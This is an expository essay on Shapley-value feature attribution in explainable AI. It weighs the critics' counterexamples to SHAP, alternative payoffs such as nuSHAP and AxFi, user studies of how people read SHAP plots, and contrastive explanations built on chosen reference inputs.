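Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, keep the Shapley formula and change the payoff. Their new payoff is the probability that the model gives the same prediction as it gives for the actual input, when only the features in $S$ are known:

$$v_s(S) = P\left(f(X) = f(x)\mid X_S = x_S\right)$$

An output now counts as 1 if it equals the prediction and as 0 if it doesn't, however far away it is.

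The two-feature model outputs 1 for two of its four inputs, those with $x_1 = 1$. The payoff is therefore 1/2 when $x_1$ is unknown and 1 when it is known, whether or not $x_2$ is known. The first feature adds 1/2 in either order and the second adds nothing, so the scores are 1/2 and 0 instead of the earlier 0 and 1/4. The same thing happens with the honours student. Only honours students get a prediction of one activity, and they make up half of the twelve possible students. Knowing home or field doesn't change that proportion, so her honours status scores 1/2 and the other two features score 0.

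So the size of the remote outputs caused the fault in both examples. With the new payoff, the predictions for arts students outside the honours programme can take any value other than 1 without changing her scores. The new payoff also works for labels such as "cat" and "dog", because it never averages them.

If the outputs are numbers, somebody has to decide how close two outputs must be to count as the same. Létoffé and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.5 for the two-feature model. Taken literally, this would count 3/2 as the same as 1, so $x_2 = 1$ would also guarantee the prediction and each feature would score 1/8. But they treat 3/2 as a different output, which is correct for any tolerance below 0.5.

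A developer can relabel the model's outputs as "same" or "different" and then run the usual SHAP package, with almost no extra computation. Létoffé and colleagues tried this on six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs between them. The package scored an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times with the original outputs and never with the relabelled ones. The trees came from the critics' own earlier counterexamples, so the test shows that relabelling can remove the fault, but not how often the fault occurs in models that people use.

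The change also has drawbacks. For the house priced 80,000 dollars above the average, the new scores contain no dollar amounts, and hardly any other house gets exactly the same price. Dividing up the 80,000 dollars requires using the size of the outputs, even though doing so is a fault when the question is what settled the prediction.

### Why the missing guarantor keeps its −1/8

The new payoff doesn't change the scores in the loan example. The model already outputs 1 or 0, and the applicant's prediction is 1, so a payoff of 1 when the prediction stays the same and 0 when it changes is identical to the model's output. The absent guarantor therefore still scores −1/8.

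Létoffé and colleagues point out that the same holds for every yes-or-no model whose prediction is 1. If the prediction is 0, the new payoff is 1 minus the old one, so every score changes sign but keeps its size. So all the reversals in yes-or-no models remain, including the 151 in the meningitis tree.

The repair is narrow, as the two-feature model shows. If we change the model's output at (0, 0) from −1/2 to 1, the first feature is still the only one that guarantees the prediction at (1, 1). But the input (0, 0), which lacks that feature, now gets the same prediction. The payoffs become those of the loan example, and the irrelevant second feature scores −1/8.

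The other possible cause is that Shapley values count every set of features. If we counted only the step in which a feature joins all the others, every irrelevant feature in any model would score 0, because changing an irrelevant feature by itself never changes the prediction. But this is a poor repair, because it still gives an applicant with both qualifications no credit for either. In the original two-feature model, it also gives the decisive feature −1/4, because learning $x_1$ last lowers the forecast from 5/4 to 1.

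We can also keep every set and change the payoff again, to 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. In the loan example, this payoff is 1 whenever the income is known and 0 otherwise, so the income scores 1 and the absent guarantor scores 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that, with this payoff, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

| Feature | Score with the average output | Score with the chance of the same prediction | Score with "guaranteed or not" |
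| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-feature model: $x_1$ (decisive) | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Two-feature model: $x_2$ | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Student: honours status (decisive) | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Student: home | 1/12 | 0 | 0 |
| Student: field | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Loan: high income (decisive) | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1 |
| Loan: absent guarantor | −1/8 | −1/8 | 0 |

All three columns count every set of features, so doing that can't by itself be the error. The −1/8 arises because some sets leave out income, and the payoff for those sets averages over the incomes the applicant might have had.

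### The defence that the scores measure something else

If averaging over unknown values produces the −1/8, a defender can reply that the score averages two correct changes in a forecast. A loan officer who has read only the line about the guarantor should lower her forecast from 3/4 to 1/2, a change of −1/4. If she already knows the income, the line about the guarantor should not change her forecast. The average of −1/4 and 0 is −1/8.

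The score does not break the dummy property either, because the absent guarantor changes one payoff. When features are independent, the dummy property guarantees a score of zero for any feature that never affects the model's output. The critics also want a zero for any feature that is irrelevant to the prediction at hand, even if it matters for other inputs. The guarantor matters for applicants without a high income, and the average over unknown incomes includes them.

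Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate this defence in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*. They consider the objection that relevance and Shapley scores might be "different and unrelated measures of feature importance", so that a disagreement between them would not be a problem. They reply that a feature can be all-important for a prediction and score 0, while the largest score goes to a feature that plays no part in explaining the prediction and doesn't have to change for the prediction to change. They can't see any meaning for the scores that would keep such results from misleading a decision-maker.

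Huang and Marques-Silva also judge the scores by what their proponents claimed for them. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko (2010) wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0, and that any effect the features might have on the output "will be reflected in the generated contributions". Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge that the paper doesn't formally define "influence" or "effect", and they take both words in their ordinary sense.

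I think the first promise holds but the second doesn't. Štrumbelj and Kononenko offered the first as a gloss on one of the axioms, and it is true if "no influence" means what the dummy property means, and false only if it means irrelevance to this one prediction. The second promise fails even on the defenders' own terms. In the two-feature model, learning $x_1$ changes the forecast whether it is learned first or second, and the score of 0 reflects neither change.

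Huang and Marques-Silva add that a single counterexample is enough to refute a theory. That is a fair argument against a general claim, such as that a feature with a larger score always did more to settle the prediction. But their counterexamples don't refute the claim that a score is an average change in a forecast, because the scores in them are exactly that average.

The remaining part of their answer is that the scores mislead the people who read them. This may well be true, but it is a claim about readers, which worked examples cannot establish.

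### How people read the scores

The early evidence from SHAP's developers was favourable. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) reports a study in which 34 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a small decision tree that predicted disease risk from fever and cough. The participants, who were not selected for knowledge of machine learning, divided the credit between the two symptoms as they saw fit. The most common answer was an equal split, which SHAP also gives. Fewer people gave more credit to fever, the first feature in the tree, and fewer still gave more to cough.

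This is weaker support than it looks. When there are only two features, equal Shapley scores mean that each has the same payoff by itself, so any rule that treats like features alike would split the credit equally. The participants agreed with symmetry, but the example had no irrelevant feature, so it couldn't show whether they would have accepted a score like the −1/8.

Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Weerts and colleagues (2019), who tested SHAP on people and found no evidence that it helped them judge whether predictions were correct. An explanation can fail to help with that task without being misleading.

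In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues looked more closely at what people think the numbers are. They first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that used 1994 census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Five used the SHAP package, and six used a GAM with its own plots. The researchers had planted problems in the data, for example by replacing the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38. On average the participants noticed 2.5 of six problems, yet they rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One SHAP user said, "I didn't fully grasp what SHAP values were," but assumed that such a popular tool must be showing them for a reason.

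Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, of whom 97 saw SHAP plots and 100 saw GAM plots. They asked them, among other things, to describe what the score axis meant. These are the results for plots that explained a single prediction:

| Description of the score axis | Share of participants |
| --- | --- |
| Accurate | 5.6% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% |
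| Showed no understanding | 54.6% |

People who didn't understand the plots often mistook the scores for the labels in the data or the model's predictions. Someone who thinks that −1/8 is a prediction doesn't know what kind of number it is, which is a more basic mistake than the one the critics worry about, confusing an average with a guarantee.

The percentages combine the two groups, so we can't tell from them how many SHAP users understood the scores. SHAP users answered fewer factual questions about the plots correctly than GAM users, and they found the task more demanding. But the two groups saw explanations of different models, so the Shapley formula may not explain these differences.

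Kaur and colleagues also rearranged the feature names in the plots they gave to about half of each group, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident in the model than the others, but no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, and they rated the model about as ready for deployment. People with more experience of machine learning were more sceptical.

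Even careful practitioners can lose track of the baseline. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 24 of 25 data scientists said that scores from different explanation methods are not directly comparable. They were right, but the reason given was that SHAP's scores add up to the probability of the predicted class, which leaves out the baseline. In the loan example, the model approves the applicant with certainty, but the scores add up to only 1/4 because the baseline accounts for the other 3/4. A reader who forgets the baseline will have trouble seeing a score as a change from the model's average prediction.

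Some of the confusion comes from how SHAP plots are drawn. Eight SHAP users in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) said that the plots confused them very much, and they complained that the scale changed from one plot to the next. SHAP draws long bars even when every feature contributes little, so a hasty reader could mistake small scores for large ones. None of the SHAP users called the plots entirely unhelpful, and these eight had scored higher than others on one of the tasks. A fixed scale would solve this problem without changing the payoff.

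A clear display may also lead people to read too much into it. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, asked 200 people to judge two statements about each explanation they saw, one about something the explanation showed and one that went beyond what it could show. People understood feature importance better than counterfactual explanations or a description of the model, but they were also more likely to draw conclusions from it that it didn't support. Those who did so were more confident than those who recognised its limits. The models were a logistic regression and a decision tree. The importance scores were not SHAP's, so people may over-read any list of important features, regardless of how it was calculated.

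Experts were still divided over SHAP in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), which asked them what explanations should provide under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. One said that SHAP explanations made it possible to understand the model, while two others thought they might mislead. Some saw a use for them because a customer who doesn't understand the scores could still learn where to ask further questions. This modest use is sensible, but the applicant with −1/8 next to "no guarantor" would ask about the wrong thing.

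Few readers, then, seem to understand that the scores are average changes in a forecast. The critics are right that the correct definition offers little protection to someone who doesn't know it. Their more specific claim, that people read a score as the feature's part in determining this prediction, is plausible but harder to support from these results, because Kaur and colleagues asked what the axis meant, not what a reader would conclude from a score. The pairs of statements used by Xuan and colleagues would suit a direct test. One could show people the loan scores and ask whether the forecast should fall for someone known only to have no guarantor, and whether this applicant would have done better with one. The answer is yes to the first question and no to the second, so a reader who says yes to both has made the mistake the critics describe.

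## Shapley values rebuilt on sufficient feature sets

The critics no longer want to do away with Shapley values. In 2023 Huang and Marques-Silva published papers with "refutation" in their titles. Since 2024 they and Létoffé have worked on a replacement that keeps the Shapley formula and changes only the payoff, to the "guaranteed or not" rule that gave the missing guarantor a score of 0. Marques-Silva (2026) still called rigorous explanation with SHAP a myth in a conference talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, but subtitled the talk "From SHAP to nuSHAP", after the program that estimates the new scores.

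Létoffé and colleagues don't think replacing the average with a reference input is enough. Their example is a model that outputs 1 if $x_1 = 1$ and $2x_2$ otherwise. At (1, 1), the value of $x_1$ guarantees the output. With (0, 0) as the reference input, the payoffs are 0 for no features, 1 for $x_1$, 2 for $x_2$ and 1 for both, so $x_1$ has a Shapley value of 0 and $x_2$ has a Shapley value of 1.

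### Features as voters

The new payoff comes from the study of voting. In 1954 Shapley and Martin Shubik measured voters' power with a payoff of 1 for any group that can pass a motion and 0 for any other group. If voters join one at a time in a random order, exactly one of them turns a losing group into a winning one, and a voter's power is the chance of being that person. For features, the payoff is

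$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f(z)=f(x) \text{ for every possible input } z \text{ with } z_S=x_S\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A loan officer who reads an applicant's file in a random order can stop as soon as nothing on the unread lines could change the decision. A feature's new score is the chance that its line is the one that lets her stop. She always stops at exactly one line, so the scores add up to 1. (This assumes that the model doesn't give everybody the same answer.)

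The table shows which feature lets her stop in three models at the input (1, 1). The last model is the two-feature one in which $x_1$ scored 0 and the irrelevant $x_2$ scored 1/4.

| Order | $x_1$ AND $x_2$ | $x_1$ OR $x_2$ | Two-feature model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1$ first | $x_2$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| $x_2$ first | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1$ |
| **New scores** | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 |

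With three features, the scores start to differ in degree. The lender who approves residents with a high income or a guarantor gives us Shapley's glove market again, with residency as the left glove. For the resident who has both, residency scores 2/3 and the other two features score 1/6 each. The meningitis patient's age, together with either his area or the absence of vomiting, settles his prediction. If no other combination settles it, age scores 2/3 and the other two features score 1/6 each. The absence of petechiae, which used to outrank two of these three features, scores 0.

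The AND and OR columns have the same scores, although the AND model needed both values and the OR model needed only one. To see why, suppose that in some order $x_1$ is the feature that lets the officer stop. If every feature starts out fixed and they are released one at a time in the reverse order, a different prediction first becomes possible when $x_1$ is released. A feature is therefore as likely to complete a guarantee as to complete a set that can overturn the prediction, and Létoffé and colleagues prove that the two payoffs always give equal scores. An applicant who wants to know whether she would still get the loan without one of her qualifications needs the AXps or CXps themselves.

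### Zeros that can be trusted

Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. If adding a feature to an insufficient set makes the set sufficient, the enlarged set contains an AXp. This AXp must include the new feature, or the set would have been sufficient already. An irrelevant feature belongs to no AXp, so it never lets the officer stop. Conversely, a relevant feature belongs to some AXp, and it lets her stop whenever she reads the rest of that AXp first and this feature next.

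The scores also no longer depend on how the classes are numbered. When the model predicts "cat", even merging "dog" and "horse" into one class doesn't change any score. Nor do the scores depend on how common each input is, as long as it remains possible, so they don't require unrealistic assumptions such as half the patients being in a coma.

Someone still has to decide which inputs are possible. In the example from Janzing and colleagues, the model uses its first input and ignores the second, which is an exact copy of the first. At (1, 1), the new scores are 1 and 0 if we allow all combinations of inputs, but 1/2 each if we allow only equal pairs.

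### The loss of size and direction

The new scores can't be negative, because once some feature values guarantee a prediction, learning another value can't undo that guarantee. For a very small flat in a good location, the ordinary Shapley score would be positive for location, which raises the predicted rent, and negative for size, which lowers it. The new scores would be positive for both.

The new scores also don't reflect the size of each feature's effect. In $10x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 1), where each feature is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the ordinary Shapley values are 10 and 1. If any change in the output counts, both feature values are needed to guarantee the output, so the new scores are 1/2 each. Kumar and colleagues used this equal split to show why a linear model needs something better.

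We can bring back some of the difference by ignoring small changes, but the result depends on the tolerance:

| Largest change in output that we ignore | New scores of $x_1$, $x_2$ |
| --- | --- |
| Less than 2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| At least 2 but less than 20 | 1, 0 |
| At least 20 but less than 22 | 1/2, 1/2 |

In the last row, fixing either value is enough, because the output moves by 22 only when both change. No choice of tolerance gives scores in a ten-to-one ratio.

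Additivity also loses its practical meaning. Suppose one lending model requires a high income and a guarantor, and a second requires only the income. For an applicant who has both, the new scores for income and guarantor are 1/2 and 1/2 in the first model and 1 and 0 in the second. If the lender averages the two models' outputs, the averaged model outputs 1 only for applicants with both qualifications, so her scores are 1/2 each rather than the averages, 3/4 and 1/4. The axiom still holds for sums of payoff functions, but adding two models no longer adds their payoffs.

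None of this matters much to someone who only wants to know what settled a yes-or-no decision.

### How nuSHAP estimates the scores

Létoffé and colleagues prove that the new scores are NP-hard to compute exactly for one family of logical circuits, although fast algorithms exist for ordinary Shapley scores on the same circuits. NP-hard means that nobody expects to find a fast method that always works. The new scores are hard to compute because they are meant to be nonzero for relevant features and zero for the rest. A fast way to compute them would therefore also be a fast way to identify the relevant features, and that problem is already hard for these circuits.

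So nuSHAP samples. It uses a method that Javier Castro, Daniel Gómez and Juan Tejada published in 2009:

1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Add them one at a time, checking after each whether the known values are now sufficient.
3. Give one point to the feature that made them sufficient.
4. Repeat many times and divide each feature's points by the number of orders.

The user chooses a margin of error and how often the estimate may fall outside it. The experiments with nuSHAP used a margin of 0.0015 and a 1.5% chance of falling outside it, which can require more than 600,000 feature orderings by the normal approximation. An irrelevant feature never gets a point, so its estimate is exactly zero however few orderings the program draws. A relevant feature that seldom completes a sufficient set can also get an estimate of zero.

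The check in step 2 takes the most computation. A solver can do it for the whole model, and for decision trees and some other models it is fast. For complex models, hundreds of thousands of solver calls would take far too long, so nuSHAP instead checks the known values against a sample of inputs and their predictions. *The Explanation Game* calls explanations of this kind "data-accurate, but not model-accurate".

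This is a large concession, since the zeros now hold only for the sample. A relevant feature can score zero if no input in the sample reveals its role. Rare values can also give irrelevant features credit. If each of a patient's ten measurements is unique in the sample, whichever comes first gets the point and all ten score 1/10, just as conditional removal gave equal scores on the noisy diabetes data. nuSHAP can count near matches as equal, but this raises the same problem of choosing how near they must be.

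### How far nuSHAP and SHAP disagree

*The Explanation Game* compares the two programs on 50 predictions from each of ten data tables and 20 predictions from MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. To make the comparison fair, nuSHAP used the same sampled inputs that SHAP had generated.

Rank-biased overlap measured the agreement between two rankings. It finds the share of features common to both rankings' top one, top two, and so on, then adds these shares with decreasing weights. The settings used here, a persistence of 0.5 and a depth of 5, give weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, so the top feature counts heavily and features below fifth place don't count.

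The table gives the mean overlap when SHAP's features are ranked by signed score and by absolute score. I have added the overlap expected from two random rankings of $n$ features, which on average share a fraction $d/n$ of their top $d$ features.

| Data | Model | Features | Overlap, signed | Overlap, absolute | Random rankings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iris | Decision tree | 4 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
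| mux6 | Decision tree | 6 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| corral | Logistic regression | 6 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| adult | Logistic regression | 14 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| connect_4 | Nearest neighbours | 42 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| spectf | Nearest neighbours | 44 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| spambase | Nearest neighbours | 57 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| coil2000 | Boosted trees | 85 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
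| clean1 | Boosted trees | 166 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| dna | Boosted trees | 180 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| MNIST | Neural network | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Létoffé and colleagues' summary of these results, "essentially no correlation", is fair for MNIST and nearly so for coil2000, but strange for iris and mux6. On all ten tables, the two programs agree more than random rankings would. Agreement also varies widely between predictions, which the averages don't show. On the adult data, the overlap with SHAP's signed ranking ranged from 0.08 for one prediction to 0.96 for another.

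*The Explanation Game* describes it as surprising that the overlap is never 1, even on corral and mux6, but this may be an artefact of the settings. The first five weights add up to only 31/32, so if the calculation stops at fifth place, identical rankings score 0.97, or 0.94 on iris, which has four features. These were the highest overlaps on mux6 and iris respectively, which suggests that some of the rankings matched perfectly. Ties can also lower the overlap, because features with equal scores are ordered arbitrarily, and the new payoff produces many ties.

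The corral and mux6 models each have six yes-or-no features, so there are 64 possible inputs, and the samples contained almost all of them. A guarantee over such a sample is practically a guarantee over the whole model. For MNIST, the average sample was about 2,900 images, a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so the complete disagreement there is weak evidence of what true guarantees would look like.

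*The Explanation Game* also concludes that SHAP's rankings were misleading in almost all the tests, but this follows only if nuSHAP's ranking is the standard. If SHAP were the standard, the same table would imply that nuSHAP is misleading, and for a model like $10x_1 + x_2$ that conclusion would be reasonable. The critics define a score as misleading if it is zero for a relevant feature or nonzero for an irrelevant one, and two rankings can differ a good deal without either error. Counting how often SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one would have tested the critics' claim more directly, at least on corral and mux6, where the sample is nearly complete.

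The two programs are comparable in speed. nuSHAP took 1.5 to 4.5 seconds per prediction on the tabular datasets and 49 seconds on MNIST, while SHAP took up to 28 seconds on the tabular datasets and 281 seconds on MNIST.

### Other ways to score guarantees

The Shapley formula isn't the only way to turn a prediction's AXps into scores. Jinqiang Yu, Alexey Ignatiev and Peter Stuckey proposed formal feature attribution, which scores a feature by how often it occurs in AXps. Gagan Biradar and colleagues (2024) studied several ways of combining AXps and the axioms behind them, borrowing from the indices political scientists use to measure voting power. As Létoffé and colleagues point out, that study left out the Shapley-Shubik index, and the new scores fill this gap.

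All these methods give zero to irrelevant features, but they can disagree about the relevant ones. Suppose a lender approves anyone who owns a house, and also anyone with a high income and at least one of three supports: savings, a guarantor or a long-held job. An applicant has all five. Her four AXps are the house alone and her income paired with each of the three supports in turn.

| Feature | Share of AXps that contain it | Shapley score with the new payoff |
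| --- | --- | --- |
| House | 1/4 | 0.55 |
| High income | 3/4 | 0.30 |
| Each support | 1/4 | 0.05 |

Ranked by frequency, income comes first, and the house ties with the applicant's savings even though the house would have been enough on its own. The Shapley formula puts the house first, because the officer can stop once she reads it, wherever it comes in the order, unless she has already read the income and a support. I find the Shapley ranking more sensible here. But a reader who wants to look through the list of AXps can correctly learn from the frequency ranking that most of them involve income.

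Huang and colleagues also criticize their own payoff as "coarse-grained", because it gives a set that rules out nearly every adversarial example the same 0 as a set that rules out none. In their three-feature model, where fixing any two features guarantees the prediction, each feature gets a score of 1/3, although fixing feature 3 excludes twice as many adversarial examples as fixing feature 2.

Their alternative, AxFi, uses the number of excluded adversarial examples as the payoff, divided by the number of CXps. It counts only adversarial examples in which every change is necessary, so each one belongs to a single CXp. The Shapley formula then shares each CXp's adversarial examples equally among its features. In the three-feature model, one example changes features 1 and 2, four change features 1 and 3, and two change features 2 and 3:

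$$\phi_1=\tfrac13\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac42\right)=\tfrac56 \qquad \phi_2=\tfrac13\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac22\right)=\tfrac12 \qquad \phi_3=\tfrac13\left(\tfrac42+\tfrac22\right)=1$$

A second version uses the Banzhaf index, which averages equally over all sets of other features instead of over all orders. It gives the same scores here and differs only when a CXp has three or more features.

Counting adversarial examples restores some information about degree, but the count depends on how finely each feature's scale is divided. Feature 2 scores lowest partly because it has only one other value to change to, while features 1 and 3 have two. The AxFi software uses proportions of adversarial examples instead of raw counts, which reduces the problem but requires an assumption about how likely each value is.

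Huang and colleagues tested AxFi against SHAP and a weighted form of formal feature attribution. On decision trees, AxFi was the fastest of the three, partly because the researchers had to use a slow general-purpose version of SHAP. On boosted trees trained to classify vehicles, both formal methods took hundreds of thousands of times as long as SHAP.

On data about whether released prisoners reoffend, the Shapley and Banzhaf versions of AxFi usually picked nearly the same top features, but AxFi and formal feature attribution often picked different ones. For one prisoner, AxFi, formal feature attribution and SHAP all picked the same top four features (age, prison violations, prior convictions and whether the crime was against property), though in different orders. Below those four, formal feature attribution ranked months served above being married, and AxFi did the reverse. Both methods start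 from proven guarantees about the same model, so we can't use the proofs to decide which ranking to prefer.

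## Why this outcome rather than another

A set of feature values that guarantees a prediction rules out every other outcome. People who ask why something happened often want to know only why it happened rather than one particular alternative. The philosopher Peter Lipton held in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) that we explain an event by giving its causes. He called the event the fact and the alternative that didn't happen the foil. A cause can explain a fact against one foil but not another. Lipton argues in *Making a Difference* that when there is a famine in India, the drought may explain why it happened this year rather than in other years, while the failure to store food may explain why it happened in India rather than in other countries.

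His rule is to look for a cause of the fact with no counterpart in the foil. Suppose Smith has paresis, which untreated syphilis can cause, and Jones doesn't. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis, but only if Jones didn't have syphilis.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences and concluded that people explain why an event happened rather than some alternative, called a foil, which they often leave unstated. He also found that people select only a few of an event's causes. For example, a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident can contain some 30 causes, but people cite one or two. Asked why the Challenger space shuttle exploded, they mention the faulty seals but not the oxygen in the air, which is there at every launch.

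Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who hold that some explanations have no foil, because someone who is merely curious may just want to know how something came about. But someone who complains about a refused loan presumably does have a foil in mind, which is the approval they hoped for.

### The average as a foil

Shapley scores do have a foil, which is the average output. They add up to the prediction minus this baseline, so Kumar and colleagues read them as an answer to "Why $f(x)$ rather than $E(f(x))$?". They object that when no actual case has the average output, as in the loan example, nobody who understood the situation would have expected it.

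An average that real people do receive can be an even worse foil. Watson (2021), in *Rational Shapley Values*, trained a model on German credit data to predict whether an applicant would get a loan. The average prediction was 0.70 and the threshold for approval was 0.74, so the 189 applicants between the two were refused. Their ordinary Shapley scores still add up to zero or slightly more, because the scores explain how their predictions differ from the average, not why they fell short of the threshold. Computing the scores exactly or using a better removal rule doesn't fix this.

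Each step in the Shapley calculation is a contrast between the payoff with a feature and the payoff without it. Kumar and colleagues also doubt that averaging these contrasts gives a sensible summary, because people find some much more meaningful than others. They quote an example from Miller, in which some beetles grow longer wings at certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. On Lipton's view, the temperature better explains why one beetle has long wings in contrast to a beetle whose wings would not change, because the temperature was necessary and neither mutation was. This holds even if we know which mutation was responsible. Kumar and colleagues think this preference for the temperature fundamentally conflicts with dividing the credit among the temperature and the mutations.

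### Choosing the cases to compare with

Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly (2019) answer the complaint about the average by letting the user replace it. Their paper, *The Explanation Game*, predates the critics' paper of the same name by six years. They start from comparisons with a single reference input $r$, as in Baseline Shapley. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(r)$ and explain why the output is $f(x)$ rather than $f(r)$. A feature with the same value in both inputs scores zero, much as Lipton's rule excludes causes that the fact and the foil share.

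Additivity, which critics call a mathematical convenience, is useful here because it makes scores under marginal removal equal to averages of these single-reference scores. The choice of references determines which question the scores answer, and Merrick and Taly want users to make that choice deliberately. If grading software gives a student a B+, they suggest comparing her work with submissions that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with the whole pool.

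The model $f = 3a + 2b$ shows how much can depend on the choice. At the input (1, 1) its output is 5.

| Reference $(a, b)$ | Output for the reference | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| (0.9, 2) | 6.7 | 0.3 | −2 |
| Both, weighted equally | 3.35 | 1.65 | 0 |

Compared with (0, 0), both features raise the output. Compared with (0.9, 2), the output is lower by 1.7, and $b$ is the reason. Both rows are correct answers to different questions. The last row is also correct, but a reader could take the zero to mean that $b$ had no effect, when $b$ changed the output by 2 in each comparison.

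The same approach answers part of the beetle objection. Suppose the model outputs 1 if the temperature is right and the beetle has at least one of the two mutations, and the beetle being explained has both.

| Beetle used for comparison | Temperature | Mutation 1 | Mutation 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other temperature, no mutations | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Other temperature, both mutations | 1 | 0 | 0 |
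| Same temperature, no mutations | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

All three comparison beetles have normal wings, so "a beetle whose wings would not change" could mean any of them. In the top two rows, temperature scores highest, as Lipton would want. In the bottom row it scores zero, which is also correct by his rule, because both beetles lived at the same temperature.

But the objection still holds if the beetle has only one mutation. If we compare it with a beetle that has neither mutation and is at a different temperature, the temperature and the mutation now score 1/2 each. Lipton prefers the temperature because another mutation would have done just as well. The scores can't reflect this, because neither beetle has that other mutation.

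### What a change of reference does to real scores

Merrick and Taly tested their proposal on a model that predicts whether LendingClub's borrowers will default. The model gave one applicant with a high income a risk of 0.28, too high for approval. When she was compared with all applicants, whose average risk was 0.14, her credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00. When she was compared only with accepted applicants, whose average risk was 0.05, the attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03.

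Merrick and Taly call the two sets of scores "quite different" and say the usual set would mislead us into thinking that these three features didn't matter. They are right, though the number of recently opened accounts has by far the highest score in both sets, at 0.10 and 0.11. The three features together account for about a third of the gap between her and the accepted applicants. The confidence intervals are narrower than 0.001 in both sets, so sampling doesn't explain the difference.

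The effect is larger in their model of who earns more than $50,000 a year. They picked a well-educated person with a surprisingly low prediction, about 0.06. They then computed the scores against each reference separately and grouped the references that gave similar scores.

| References | Share | Average output | Capital gain | Education | Marital status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.24 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
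| Group 1 | 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.01 | −0.15 | −0.28 |
| Group 2 | 55.3% | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Group 3 | 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.70 | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| Group 4 | 28.0% | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.21 |
| Group 5 | 2.1% | 0.67 | 0.01 | −0.47 | −0.14 |

More than half the comparisons are with people whose predictions are about as low as this person's, and these comparisons explain almost nothing. Education scores −0.01 overall, but it lowers the prediction by 0.47 against one small group and raises it by 0.08 against a larger one. Someone asking why this person got a lower prediction than people who seem likely to earn well would learn much more from groups 1, 3 and 5 than from the top row.

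Drawing reference inputs uniformly from the whole range of possible values would be no better. Nearly all of these inputs have a capital gain, although over 90% of the people in the data have none. Capital gain then gets a score of −0.79, which obscures the scores of all the other features.

Opposite effects can also cancel when scores are averaged across comparisons. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day had an average score of 3 for a prediction of 210 rentals, while temperature scored 47. Yet the hour had the largest score of any feature, positive or negative, in over 60% of the individual comparisons. They recommend looking at the spread of the scores before relying on the average.

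### Fitting the references to the person who asks

Watson goes further and argues that the right references depend on what the person wants to do with the explanation. In his method, she specifies which outcomes to compare hers with, which features to hold fixed, and how to fill in the others. The cases that fit this description form what he calls the relevant subspace, and the method uses the Shapley formula to summarize how she differs from them.

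One of the 189 borderline applicants, whom Watson calls Ruth, has a prediction of 0.73. He compares her with successful applicants who share her demographic characteristics. On the log-odds scale, the length of her loan scores −0.115, because it is about twice as long as theirs. The amount scores 0.061, so it helped slightly although it was above their average. These scores address her refusal, which the ordinary ones don't. Watson draws attention to the length of the loan because she could shorten it, but her age of 26 has a larger negative score, −0.168. (Whether a shorter loan would get her approved is a separate matter.)

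Watson adds an axiom he calls rationality. Scores are rational if no other choice of references would lead the person reading the scores to an action with a higher expected reward. He states a theorem that only his scores satisfy both this axiom and the usual ones. However, two sets of references can lead to equally good decisions but give different scores, so the axiom doesn't always determine a single explanation.

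A harder problem is that the reward depends on what the scores lead the person to believe. Watson describes a young Black defendant who must decide whether to sue the makers of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The defendant values suing at 5 if the program is biased and −1 if it isn't, and not suing at 0. If he thinks the probability of bias is $p$, suing is worth $6p - 1$ to him. Suppose one set of references leads him to a probability of 0.6, which makes suing worth 2.6, and another leads him to 0.8, which makes it worth 3.8. Watson's procedure picks the second set. The defendant would sue in either case, so the procedure has picked the references that make his case look stronger without improving his decision.

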